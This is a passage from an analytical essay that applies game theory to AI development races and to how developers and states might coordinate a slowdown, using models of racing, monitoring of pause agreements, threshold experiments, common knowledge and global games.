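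Restraint is a strategic complement in these tables only if the first racer adds more risk than the second. In the prisoner's dilemma, each racer adds 20 percentage points of risk, and a developer loses 1.2 by restraining itself whether or not its rival races. In the stag hunt, the first racer adds 30 points and the second adds 20. If a rival is already racing, it has added most of the risk, so a developer gains less by restraining itself.

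### What the 2026 models assume

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 to a top speed of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed slower speed, *g*. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *a* and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate *b*. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). A firm that slows down while its rival races loses more growth, (1 − *g*)*a*. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = ½, these amounts are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh compare them with the effective hazard, a single figure for the danger that racing firms would face.

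| Effective hazard | Is racing forever stable? | Is pacing stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

The middle row is the stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, against a rival committed to racing, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by first trying to slow down. This difference of only 1.5 per cent is enough to keep both firms racing.

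Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them. A firm can race in secret during the lag before deployment and keep the lead it builds. In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. If the hazard jumps to a constant level as soon as capability passes safety, their formula (with a discount rate of 3) gives a maximum lag about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. They suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the lag by revealing progress before deployment. METR's work at Anthropic fits that description, although redactions limit how much a rival can learn from it.

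*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to two states deciding whether to pause the development of superintelligence. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause. The paper assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and it measures the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

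If two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two plotted levels, the formulas give racing as the only stable outcome at costs below about 1.6. Both racing and pausing are stable between 1.6 and 8.9, and only pausing is stable above 8.9. A warning that raised both states' estimates of the cost from 1 to 3 would therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The states would still have to trust each other enough to pause.

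This changes when one state has a clear lead. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both states make the same choice, the formulas give no cost at which mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. At a cost of 2, for example, the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. A public announcement could still inform the states, but they would not have two stable outcomes to choose between.

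### The prize and the price of monitoring

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about companies. In his model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

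In Gan's model, three racing labs spend half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent. Each lab bears only a third of the risk it adds but keeps the whole advantage of finishing sooner. A lab deciding alone therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by 33 times as much as the three labs would require if they decided together.

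These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The 69 months come from the model, but labs would have to cut that share to 0.06 per cent, which is close to a halt. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers in the meantime. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent, the common rule would reduce it to 3.8 per cent.

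If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, achieving about a quarter of the improvement that the rule would bring. This is some evidence that the labs' cuts are complements, meaning that a cut by one lab encourages cuts by others, but only when the first cut is large. In the baseline, rivals do not respond to a small cut. They slow down in response to one only if the prize is more than three times what each lab would keep without it, or more than eight times if there are four labs.

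Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The labs in his model choose a constant research share at the outset, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks its promise. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish one, which is an important reason why their model allows voluntary pacing and Gan's doesn't. Gan's labs would also slow to the coordinated pace without a rule if every lab published its capability research immediately and completely, because none could then get ahead.

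Gan (2026) does allow for punishment in a companion paper about two countries, *Agreements Have a Clock*, which starts with a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3.2 and the country that pauses gets 0.6. Pausing therefore lowers a country's payoff by 0.7 if its rival pauses and by 0.4 if its rival races, so restraint starts out as a mild strategic substitute.

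Monitoring can reverse this. Suppose each country has a 50 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time to respond. The expected payoff from cheating on a rival that pauses is then (3.2 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 2.1, less than the 2.5 from pausing too. The expected payoff from pausing while the rival cheats is (0.6 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 0.8, still less than the 1.0 from racing. Each country now does best by doing what the other does. A 32 per cent chance of detection is just enough to deter cheating, though even then 68 per cent of attempts would succeed.

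The countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. In Gan's example, the weaker country initially needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts after 18 months would catch up in 7.1 months, and one that starts after 24 months would catch up in 5.7. Inspectors therefore need a bigger budget as the pause goes on, because they have less time to find a secret programme. After 18.9 months, adequate monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start if it cost twice as much.

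Close rivals have even less time. A country six months behind with the same computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too little for an agreement at Gan's baseline cost. The leading American AI companies, which Amodei describes as rarely more than a few months apart, look more like this pair than the leader and follower in the main example. But one government can inspect all of them, probably more cheaply than two rival powers can inspect each other. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, so the direction of these effects is more useful than the dates.

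### Promises that depend on other people's promises

Developers can also change the game by making conditional promises. Take the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, and suppose each can sign a contract that commits it to restraint only if the other signs too. If B signs, A gets 10 by signing and 6 by refusing. If B refuses, they both race and A gets 6 either way. Signing therefore never leaves A worse off, because A no longer risks being the only one to hold back.

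A developer that secretly breaks the contract gets 11.2 instead of 10, so the expected penalty has to be more than 1.2 to deter cheating. Without enforcement, an "I will if you will" promise doesn't change the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt the promise is easier to believe, since neither developer wants to race if it expects the other to keep its word.

An early proposal of this kind came from the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and pause work on any model that failed. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. The developer whose model failed would then investigate and add safeguards, and developers would resume work only when the models met agreed safety thresholds.

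Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organize a pause among AI developers. Developers could respond voluntarily to public pressure, sign a contract with penalties, hire the same auditor, or be required by law to pause. They thought a shared auditor was close to the best compromise between what was desirable and what was feasible. At the time, they knew of only one organization that could fill that role, ARC Evals, which later became METR. They also acknowledged that an agreement among competitors might violate antitrust law, and that a developer could pay the contractual fine and continue its work.

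With several auditors, a failed test from any one of them would have to trigger a pause for every developer, but auditors who run different tests would find it hard to agree on a common danger threshold. A developer that had fallen behind might even want its auditor to trigger a pause so that it could catch up.

Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy, which sets out the precautions it plans to take as its models improve, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the slowdown game, measures worth taking alone have a θ above 1, and those worth taking only together have a θ between 0 and 1. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also recommend restraint to everyone, because it would want its rivals to hold back. A recommendation becomes a conditional promise only if rivals can count on Anthropic to follow it once they have done so themselves.

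### Nature as the enforcer

A known danger line can make restraint stable without a contract. The economist Scott Barrett (2013) made this argument about climate change in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writing that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement". Normally, a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone, so it is tempted to leave the cuts to others. But if a catastrophe will follow when total cuts fall short of a known amount, and the other countries are doing just enough for the last country's share to make the difference, that country would bring the catastrophe on itself by shirking.

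For restraint to be a coordination problem, the benefits of avoiding the catastrophe must be high relative to the costs. Countries usually also need to know the threshold at which the catastrophe happens. If they don't, one country's shirking makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely, and the country may decide that shirking is worth the risk. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't weaken restraint in this way, because a country can weigh its costs against the average loss.

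In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

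When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, each player's equal share was 15. If the other nine players bought their shares, a player who skipped her five expensive chips would save €4.75, net of the €0.05 bonus she gave up on each, but lose €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduced the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point, which was worth at most €0.15 to its buyer. Even with the €0.05 bonus, that was less than the €1 price of an expensive chip.

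Ten groups played each version. With a known threshold, eight of the ten groups avoided catastrophe when they knew the size of the loss, and all ten avoided it when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In each of the two failures, one player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold, none of the 20 groups avoided catastrophe. When only the threshold was uncertain, on average, players proposed a target of 166 chips and their groups bought 77.

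In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then varied the width of the range. They reported on 500 students, again with ten groups of ten in each version. An expensive chip is worth buying if the range is no wider than €15 ÷ (€1 − €0.05), or 15.8 chips.

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups sure to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
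|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the last chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed on the side of the line where it was predicted to. The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and Barrett and Dannenberg found no statistically significant difference between that version and the one with a known threshold. With only ten groups in each, this is weak evidence that a little uncertainty does no harm. The results for the narrowest and widest versions match the 2012 results, so they may come from the same sessions and shouldn't count as a replication.

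Other experiments suggest the same thing. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015), all groups succeeded when the threshold was known, and uncertainty generally made outcomes worse. A later paper, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, cites earlier research in which people still cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

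### When evaluators draw different danger lines

If this carries over to AI, evaluators can safely disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, provided they all think it bad enough to justify restraint. Disagreement about where the danger begins would be much more harmful. A developer that thinks the danger could begin almost anywhere will expect a little more progress to add only a little risk, and may accept that risk to win the prize.

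However, two evaluators who each name an exact threshold create a different kind of uncertainty from one who gives a range. Suppose one evaluator in the chip game says that the threshold is 140 and the other says 160, and the players think each equally likely to be right. If everyone buys 16 chips, the group reaches 160 and is safe in either case. A player who buys none saves €6.20, net of bonuses, but has a 50 per cent chance of causing a €15 loss, an average loss of €7.50. So the players keep buying, whereas a range from 140 to 160 would have made them stop.

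Buying 14 chips each is also stable, because no player alone can raise the total from 140 to 160. Buying none is stable as well. The players then have to settle on one of three outcomes, and a public announcement could help them do so. A total of 160 is stable only if players think the stricter evaluator has at least a 41 per cent chance of being right (€6.20 ÷ €15). Barrett and Dannenberg drew their uncertain thresholds from ranges, so their experiments do not test this case.

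### How far the climate case carries over

These experiments add up all the players' chips, so one player can give more to make up for another who gives less. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable firm, so one firm's restraint can't make up for another's racing. Each developer then knows that its own restraint is essential, which strengthens Barrett's argument. But a single developer that believes the more relaxed evaluator can still cross the threshold and put everyone in danger.

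Unlike AI developers, the students had no prize for getting ahead of one another. This difference would not matter if developers knew where the line was, because a prize is worthless to a company that is sure to destroy itself by winning it. When the line is uncertain, the prize gives developers a reason to gamble that the students lacked. The experiments may therefore overstate how much uncertainty developers could face and still cooperate.

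A more basic difference is that crossing most of the thresholds AI evaluators use does not automatically cause harm. Anthropic's threshold of doubling its pace of research, for example, is set by company policy, and the actual danger might begin earlier or later. If evaluators agreed on such a threshold, it would be clearer when developers ought to act, but a developer could still cross it and hope that no harm followed.

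For climate change, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that countries do the enforcing. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. An AI agreement could likewise penalize breaches of an agreed limit on training or research. Evaluators would then have to establish whether a developer had exceeded the limit, which they may be able to do even if they disagree about where catastrophe begins.

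## How close to common knowledge must an announcement come?

An evaluator who catches a developer exceeding an agreed limit still has to get the other developers to respond. If each developer believes the report but doubts that its rivals do, they may all carry on as before. Game theorists have worked out how much of this doubt there can be before a joint response fails. The amount depends partly on how much a developer loses by acting alone.

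### Everyone knows that everyone knows

A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, and common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with Michael Chwe's model of revolts, which applies equally well to developers. Suppose each of four developers is willing to slow down if at least three of the four do. They talk only in pairs: A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. Each developer then knows that three are willing, itself and the two it talks to, so everyone knows that a slowdown could succeed.

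But A knows nothing about C. If C were unwilling, B would know it and would then need D, but B knows nothing about D. So A can't rely on B, and can't rely on D for the same reason, and nobody slows down. If A, B and C all talked to one another instead, and knew that they all did, the three of them could slow down without D and without any public announcement.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1969 that people can have common knowledge without thinking through infinitely many levels of knowledge, which nobody can do. In his account, common knowledge of a fact rests on a public event. Everyone knows that the event happened, anyone who knows this also knows that everyone else does, and everyone can infer the fact from the event. People must also know that they share background information and standards of reasoning. All the higher levels of knowledge follow from these conditions.

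The economist Robert Aumann gave a mathematical definition of common knowledge in 1976. It uses a list of possible states of the world. The list starts with the true state and grows to include every state that somebody in the group can't tell apart from one already on it, until there are none left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state on the list.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman has used a chain like this to argue that people never achieve common knowledge at all. In his example, Alice and Bob both look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Alice can't rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, he couldn't rule out that it looked 298 cm tall to her, and so on down. After 200 steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so they don't even have common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, another philosopher,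 Immerman, replied that the chain often breaks. For example, if Alice and Bob both knew that someone had stolen all the masts between 100 and 300 cm, they would have no heights in between to consider.

Lederman's chain of small differences hardly applies to a printed figure in an evaluator's report, because two people who read "1.9" have read the same number. But their impressions of how worrying 1.9 is can differ slightly, as impressions of the mast's height do in his example. Lederman doesn't think this matters much for coordination, because he believes people can coordinate without common knowledge. However, some situations that look very close to common knowledge don't help people coordinate.

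### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) gives the best-known example. The numbers here come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, which uses two friends trying to meet for dinner instead of two developers.

There is a 51 per cent chance that a new kind of model is safe and a 49 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Developer A finds out which, but B does not. They would like to slow down together if the model is dangerous and carry on together if it is safe.

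| | A's payoff if the model is dangerous | A's payoff if the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 2 | 0 |
| Only A slows down | −4 | −4 |
| Only B slows down | 0 | 0 |
| Neither slows down | 0 | 2 |

B's payoffs mirror A's. If A finds that the model is dangerous, its computer emails B a warning. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, which ends the exchange. Each developer can see how many messages its own computer has sent.

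If the model is safe, A carries on. That pays 2 or 0, while slowing down would pay 0 or −4.

Now suppose B has received nothing. Either the model is safe, which had a probability of 0.51, or it is dangerous and the warning was lost, which had a probability of 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049. B thinks it 91 per cent likely that the model is safe and A is carrying on. B would lose about 3.5 on average by slowing down, even if A were certain to slow down in the dangerous case, so B carries on.

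Next, suppose A has sent the warning and heard nothing back. The warning had a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, and a 9 per cent chance of arriving but B's confirmation getting lost. A therefore thinks it 53 per cent likely that B never got the warning and is carrying on. By slowing down, A could expect at best 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 4 = −1.2. So A carries on too, although it knows that the model is dangerous.

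If B has received the warning but no answer to its confirmation, it faces the same odds. It thinks the confirmation probably got lost, in which case A is carrying on, so B does the same. This reasoning repeats for every further message. Even after 17 messages, or 1,000, both developers know that the model is dangerous and know a great deal about what the other knows, but they still carry on. Each gets 1.02 on average, exactly what it would have got without email. If the state of the model were common knowledge, each could get 2.

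A more reliable connection doesn't help. If only 1 per cent of messages were lost, the developers would send an average of 100 between them, but the one still waiting for an answer would think its last message had probably been lost, by a slight margin.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rubinstein found this result counterintuitive, since most of us would expect people to act after 17 messages. But according to *Faulty Communication*, the result also holds when messages are timed more realistically, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. Developers who meet in overlapping committees might have the same problem.

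### Common p-belief

The confirmations prevent the developers from coordinating. Suppose the developers switch them off, so that A sends only one warning, which has a 90 per cent chance of arriving. A can now slow down whenever it finds danger, since its expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, and B can slow down whenever it receives the warning. Neither gains by changing only its own plan. When the model is dangerous, they succeed nine times out of ten, although they know less about each other than they did with confirmations. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, gives a similar pair of examples, in which extra information leaves two people further from common knowledge.

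In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced a way to measure how close a fact is to common knowledge. If *p* is 0.9, for example, a fact is common *p*-belief when each person is at least 90 per cent sure of it, at least 90 per cent sure that all the others are that sure too, and so on without end. When *p* is 1, this amounts to common knowledge.

Monderer and Samet also found a way to avoid checking infinitely many levels. It uses an event to which everyone assigns a probability of at least *p* whenever it happens. If everyone also assigns the fact a probability of at least *p* whenever the event happens, the fact is common *p*-belief at those times. With the single warning, the event is the warning's arrival. When it arrives, B is certain that it has, A thinks it 90 per cent likely, and both are certain of the danger, so the danger is common 0.9-belief. With the confirmations, a developer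 that has sent exactly the number of messages treated as enough thinks it only 47 per cent likely that the other has got as far, whatever that number is. The danger is therefore never common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.47.

How confident the developers need to be depends on their payoffs. A developer that gains 2 from a joint slowdown and loses 4 by slowing down alone must be at least 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or about 67 per cent, sure that the other will slow down too. The table shows how this threshold changes with the size of the loss.

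| Loss from slowing down alone | *p* needed | Single warning (0.9) | Automatic confirmations (0.47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | can work | can work |
| 4 | 0.67 | can work | fails |
| 38 | 0.95 | fails | fails |

The table has "can work" because it is also always an equilibrium for both developers to ignore the warning. Still, common *p*-belief is often enough. If a joint slowdown is worth a lot and slowing down alone isn't ruinous, an announcement can leave plenty of doubt and still get both developers to slow down. Anything that reduces the loss from acting alone, such as quicker detection of a rival's secret racing, lowers the standard the announcement has to meet.

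### When a share of the group is enough

A response by a large group rarely needs every member. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, adapted common *p*-belief to a game in which the response succeeds if at least a share *k* of the group takes part. Taking part has a cost *c*, so each participant gains 1 − *c* if the response succeeds and loses *c* if it fails. When θ is very low, the response fails no matter how many take part, and when θ is very high, it succeeds no matter how few do.

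Leaving aside actors so confident that they would act whatever the others did, an actor can sensibly take part only if it gives a probability of at least *c* to each of the following:

- θ is high enough for success to be possible.
- At least a share *k* of the group give that a probability of at least *c*.
- At least a share *k* give the previous statement a probability of at least *c*, and so on without end.

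If *k* is 0.6, four members in ten can miss or disbelieve the announcement without breaking the chain. A matching list of conditions applies to staying out, with 1 − *k* and 1 − *c* in place of *k* and *c*. Sometimes both sets of conditions hold, and then the theory allows either outcome.

To get a definite answer, Morris and Shin rank the group's members by how strongly their evidence favours acting, and add the assumption that each member thinks it is equally likely to hold any rank. Everyone for whom the outcome is open should then act when *c* + *k* is below 1, and stay out when it is above 1.

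When a member's evidence is only just strong enough for it to act, members with stronger evidence act and those with weaker evidence don't. The response succeeds if the share with stronger evidence is at least *k*. The member treats that share as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it puts the chance of success at 1 − *k*. Acting is worthwhile if that chance is more than *c*.

Suppose a response needs 60 per cent of a large group, so that the chance of success is 0.4. If *c* is 0.3, then *c* + *k* is 0.9, and the member expects to gain 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.1 by acting. If *c* is 0.5, the sum is 1.1 and the member expects to lose 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1. Everyone acts in the cheaper case and nobody does in the dearer one. As long as the outcome depends on how many take part, it makes no difference how alarming the evidence is. (A small group does a little better than the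 rule suggests. If a response needs three developers out of five, the member's own participation is a fifth of the total, which raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6.)

This depends on each developer thinking of itself as typical, an assumption that may not hold when assessments are contested. A developer that accepts a disputed warning may suspect that it is more alarmed than most, and so expect fewer others to join it. If every developer at the margin put the chance that enough others would join at 0.2 instead of 0.4, they would all stay out even at a cost of 0.3.

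### A report that everyone has heard of

When METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in November 2026, the press covered it widely. People in the industry could soon assume that their competitors had heard of it, and that their competitors assumed the same of them. The report's existence was about as close to common knowledge as anything can be among people who aren't in the same room, but it was much further from common knowledge that Anthropic was improving its models dangerously fast.

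In Lewis's terms, the report was a good public event, but people couldn't count on one another to draw the same conclusion from it. Some would have read only the headlines, so a developer that had studied the analysis couldn't assume that its rivals had. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers also had to decide how far to trust METR's judgement and guess how far others would trust it. Toby Ord disputed the method in public, so even a reader who thought him wrong had to consider that rivals might agree with him.

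These doubts multiply. Suppose two developers have each read and accepted such a report. To use invented numbers, each thinks the other is 90 per cent likely to have read the analysis, 80 per cent likely to trust the evidence behind the redactions if it has read the analysis, and 70 per cent likely to accept the method if it trusts the evidence. Each then puts the chance that the other has accepted the report at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. The danger is common 0.5-belief between them, which is too little if they need 0.67.

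A one-page summary that both were sure to read would raise the figure only to 56 per cent. If the evaluator instead settled the argument about the method, raising the 70 per cent to 95, the figure would rise to 68 per cent, which is just enough.

Each of these percentages is one developer's estimate about the other, and may be quite wrong. Both developers in the example have accepted the report, but they carry on because each underestimates the chance that the other has accepted it. A public reply can help. After Sam McCandlish replied publicly, Anthropic's rivals no longer had to guess what the company thought of the report, though they still had to guess each other's views.

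### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody reacted.

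Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks people in such groups are afraid of looking foolish, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others react. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false. In his view, people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

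Yudkowsky argued that nothing would ever do this for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, because any sign of its approach "is always going to be arguable". When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without being clever in other ways. Sceptics could interpret each later success the same way. Some leading researchers had said they would believe such AI was close once they could see how to build it, or once their own work stopped feeling difficult. Yudkowsky thought those signs would come too late to be useful.

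Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubted that even fire alarms work this way. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting among actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She suspected that alarms mostly help by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or giving people an excuse to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgement. In institutions such as schools, people also leave because someone in authority will be annoyed if they don't.

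Grace thinks concern about a danger usually builds in steps, as a few people risk embarrassment and make it easier for others to speak up. Her example is genetic engineering in the 1970s, when a small number of scientists warned of the danger despite opposition from colleagues. She also stresses that people build fire alarms. Somebody decided in advance how much smoke should set one off and taught everyone else what to do when it rang.

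A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* objected that there is very little evidence of people coordinating well ahead of a disaster without something to create common knowledge, and cited the international response to COVID-19. One of Grace's examples partly supports this objection. She mentions that several countries banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which is about as public and authoritative as a scientific announcement can be.

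Anthropic's threshold of doubling its pace of research is the kind of alarm Grace had in mind. People argued about whether the threshold had been reached, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but only for a few months. The alarm worked, though slowly, even though the company had not decided beforehand everything it would do in response.

Yudkowsky's argument that people hold back for fear of looking foolish fits the leading developers less well than it did in 2017. The four biggest have since publicly endorsed a slower pace, so embarrassment can't be their main obstacle. An alarm that made caution respectable would not remove each developer's worry about being the only one to slow down.

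### What a signed statement can make common

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was "meant to create common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously.

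A single sentence is well suited to creating near-common knowledge. Anyone who has heard of the statement has probably read all of it, and it has no redactions or methods to argue about. Readers don't have to understand AI to see that Hinton signed. The Center could therefore make it very nearly common knowledge that these people were willing to make the statement publicly, and anyone nervous about raising the subject could point to them.

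The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* describes the signatories as "establishing the risk of extinction" as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures cannot establish that. A reader who thought the scientists were mistaken, or that the executives wanted publicity, could know exactly who had signed and be no more worried than before.

The sentence also leaves out how large the risk is, where the danger begins and what anyone should do about it. That made it easier for people who disagreed about those things to sign, but developers learned little about one another's plans. In the slowdown game, the statement may have raised some developers' estimates of θ, but it gave them little reason to raise *p*, the probability that a rival will slow down too. Demis Hassabis signed it, but more than two years later, at Davos, he still supported a pause only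 if everyone else joined in.

A statement would change *p* only if it named an action and the number of others who must take it. For example, five developers could each promise to withhold any model that fails a particular test, if at least three of them sign. Fewer companies would sign such a promise than signed a sentence about priorities, but their rivals would learn more from each signature.

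## How does a public signal work when people also have private information?

Each developer tests its own models and sees results that its rivals don't. When evaluators publish a warning, a developer combines it with this private evidence, knowing that its rivals are doing the same with theirs. Global games are a way to work out how much a public signal can influence people in this position.

### Working inward from the extremes

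In the two-player slowdown game, a developer gets θ if both slow down, θ − 1 if it slows down alone and 0 if it carries on. When both know that θ is between 0 and 1, it is stable for both to slow down and also for both to carry on. Suppose instead that each developer has only a private test result, equal to θ plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that neither had any idea of θ before the test.

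A developer with a result below 0 expects to lose by slowing down even if its rival does the same, so it carries on. A developer with a result of 0.1 would slow down only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that its rival would too. But there is a 24 per cent chance that the rival's result is below 0 and that it will carry on. The developer can therefore be at most 76 per cent sure, so it also carries on. The same reasoning applies to every result up to about 0.15.

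The rival can work this out too, so each developer knows that the other will carry on at any result below 0.15. Given that, neither will slow down at results up to 0.25. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the limit to 0.31, then 0.36, and eventually 0.5.

The reasoning also works from the top down. A developer with a result above 1 slows down whatever its rival does. A developer with a result of 0.9 needs to be only 10 per cent sure that its rival will slow down. There is a 24 per cent chance that the rival's result is above 1, so the developer slows down. Repeating this step lowers the limit from 1 to 0.5, where it meets the limit from below. The only remaining strategy is to slow down if the result is above 0.5 and carry on if it is below.

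This method comes from van Damme and Carlsson's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). They proved that in two-player, two-action games, the players must choose the risk-dominant outcome as the errors become very small. Smaller errors don't bring back the second outcome. With errors a tenth as large, the first round rules out results only up to about 0.03, so the argument takes more rounds but still ends at 0.5.

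The method also determines *p*, the probability that the rival will act, which was unspecified in the slowdown game. A developer whose result is exactly 0.5 thinks its rival is equally likely to have a higher or a lower result, so *p* is one half. When θ is 0.3, both developers would gain by slowing down together, but they almost always carry on.

Developers could try to coordinate by telling each other their private results. Morris and Shin consider a version in which a player also gains or loses a little when the other player acts, whatever he does himself. If he gains nothing from it, the players can report honestly and reach the best joint outcome. If he gains, he has a reason to exaggerate, because he would like the other to act even when he doesn't plan to. AI developers probably do gain, since a developer that carries on does better if its rivals slow down. This is one reason to want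 evidence from someone who isn't competing with them.

### From two players to a crowd

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applied the method to a large group of speculators deciding whether to sell a currency whose exchange rate the government has fixed. If enough of them sell, the government abandons the fixed rate and the sellers profit from the currency's fall. If too few sell, the sellers lose their transaction costs.

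When everyone knows the state of the economy, what can happen to the currency depends on which of three ranges the economy is in. In the worst range, the government abandons the fixed rate even if nobody sells. In the best, the currency would fall too little to cover the cost of selling it. In between, the currency is "ripe for attack" and may or may not collapse. Morris and Shin observe that the European exchange rate system was ripe for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. Theories with two stable outcomes could not explain why the attacks came when they did.

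Morris and Shin gave each speculator a slightly inaccurate private signal and found a single critical state, below which the currency always collapses and above which it never does. Suppose that at state θ, a share θ of the speculators must sell to break the fixed rate, and that the currency then falls by 1 − θ. If selling costs 0.09 and everyone knows θ, either outcome is possible at any state up to 0.91. With small private errors, the currency collapses only below 0.7, according to the formula as Morris and Shin later corrected it. Raising the cost to 0.16 lowers the critical state to 0.6, so the model can predict the effect of a tax on speculation.

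The same structure fits a campaign for AI regulation. Suppose many companies each decide whether to back a binding limit on training, and the limit becomes law if the share that back it is at least 1 − θ. A higher θ means the systems are more dangerous, so legislators are more willing to act and need fewer companies behind them. A company that backs the limit gains 1 − *c* if it passes and loses *c* if it fails, perhaps because the government punishes companies that lobbied for it. A company that stays out gets 0. Economists call this a regime change game, a name that Morris and Shin credit to George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan.

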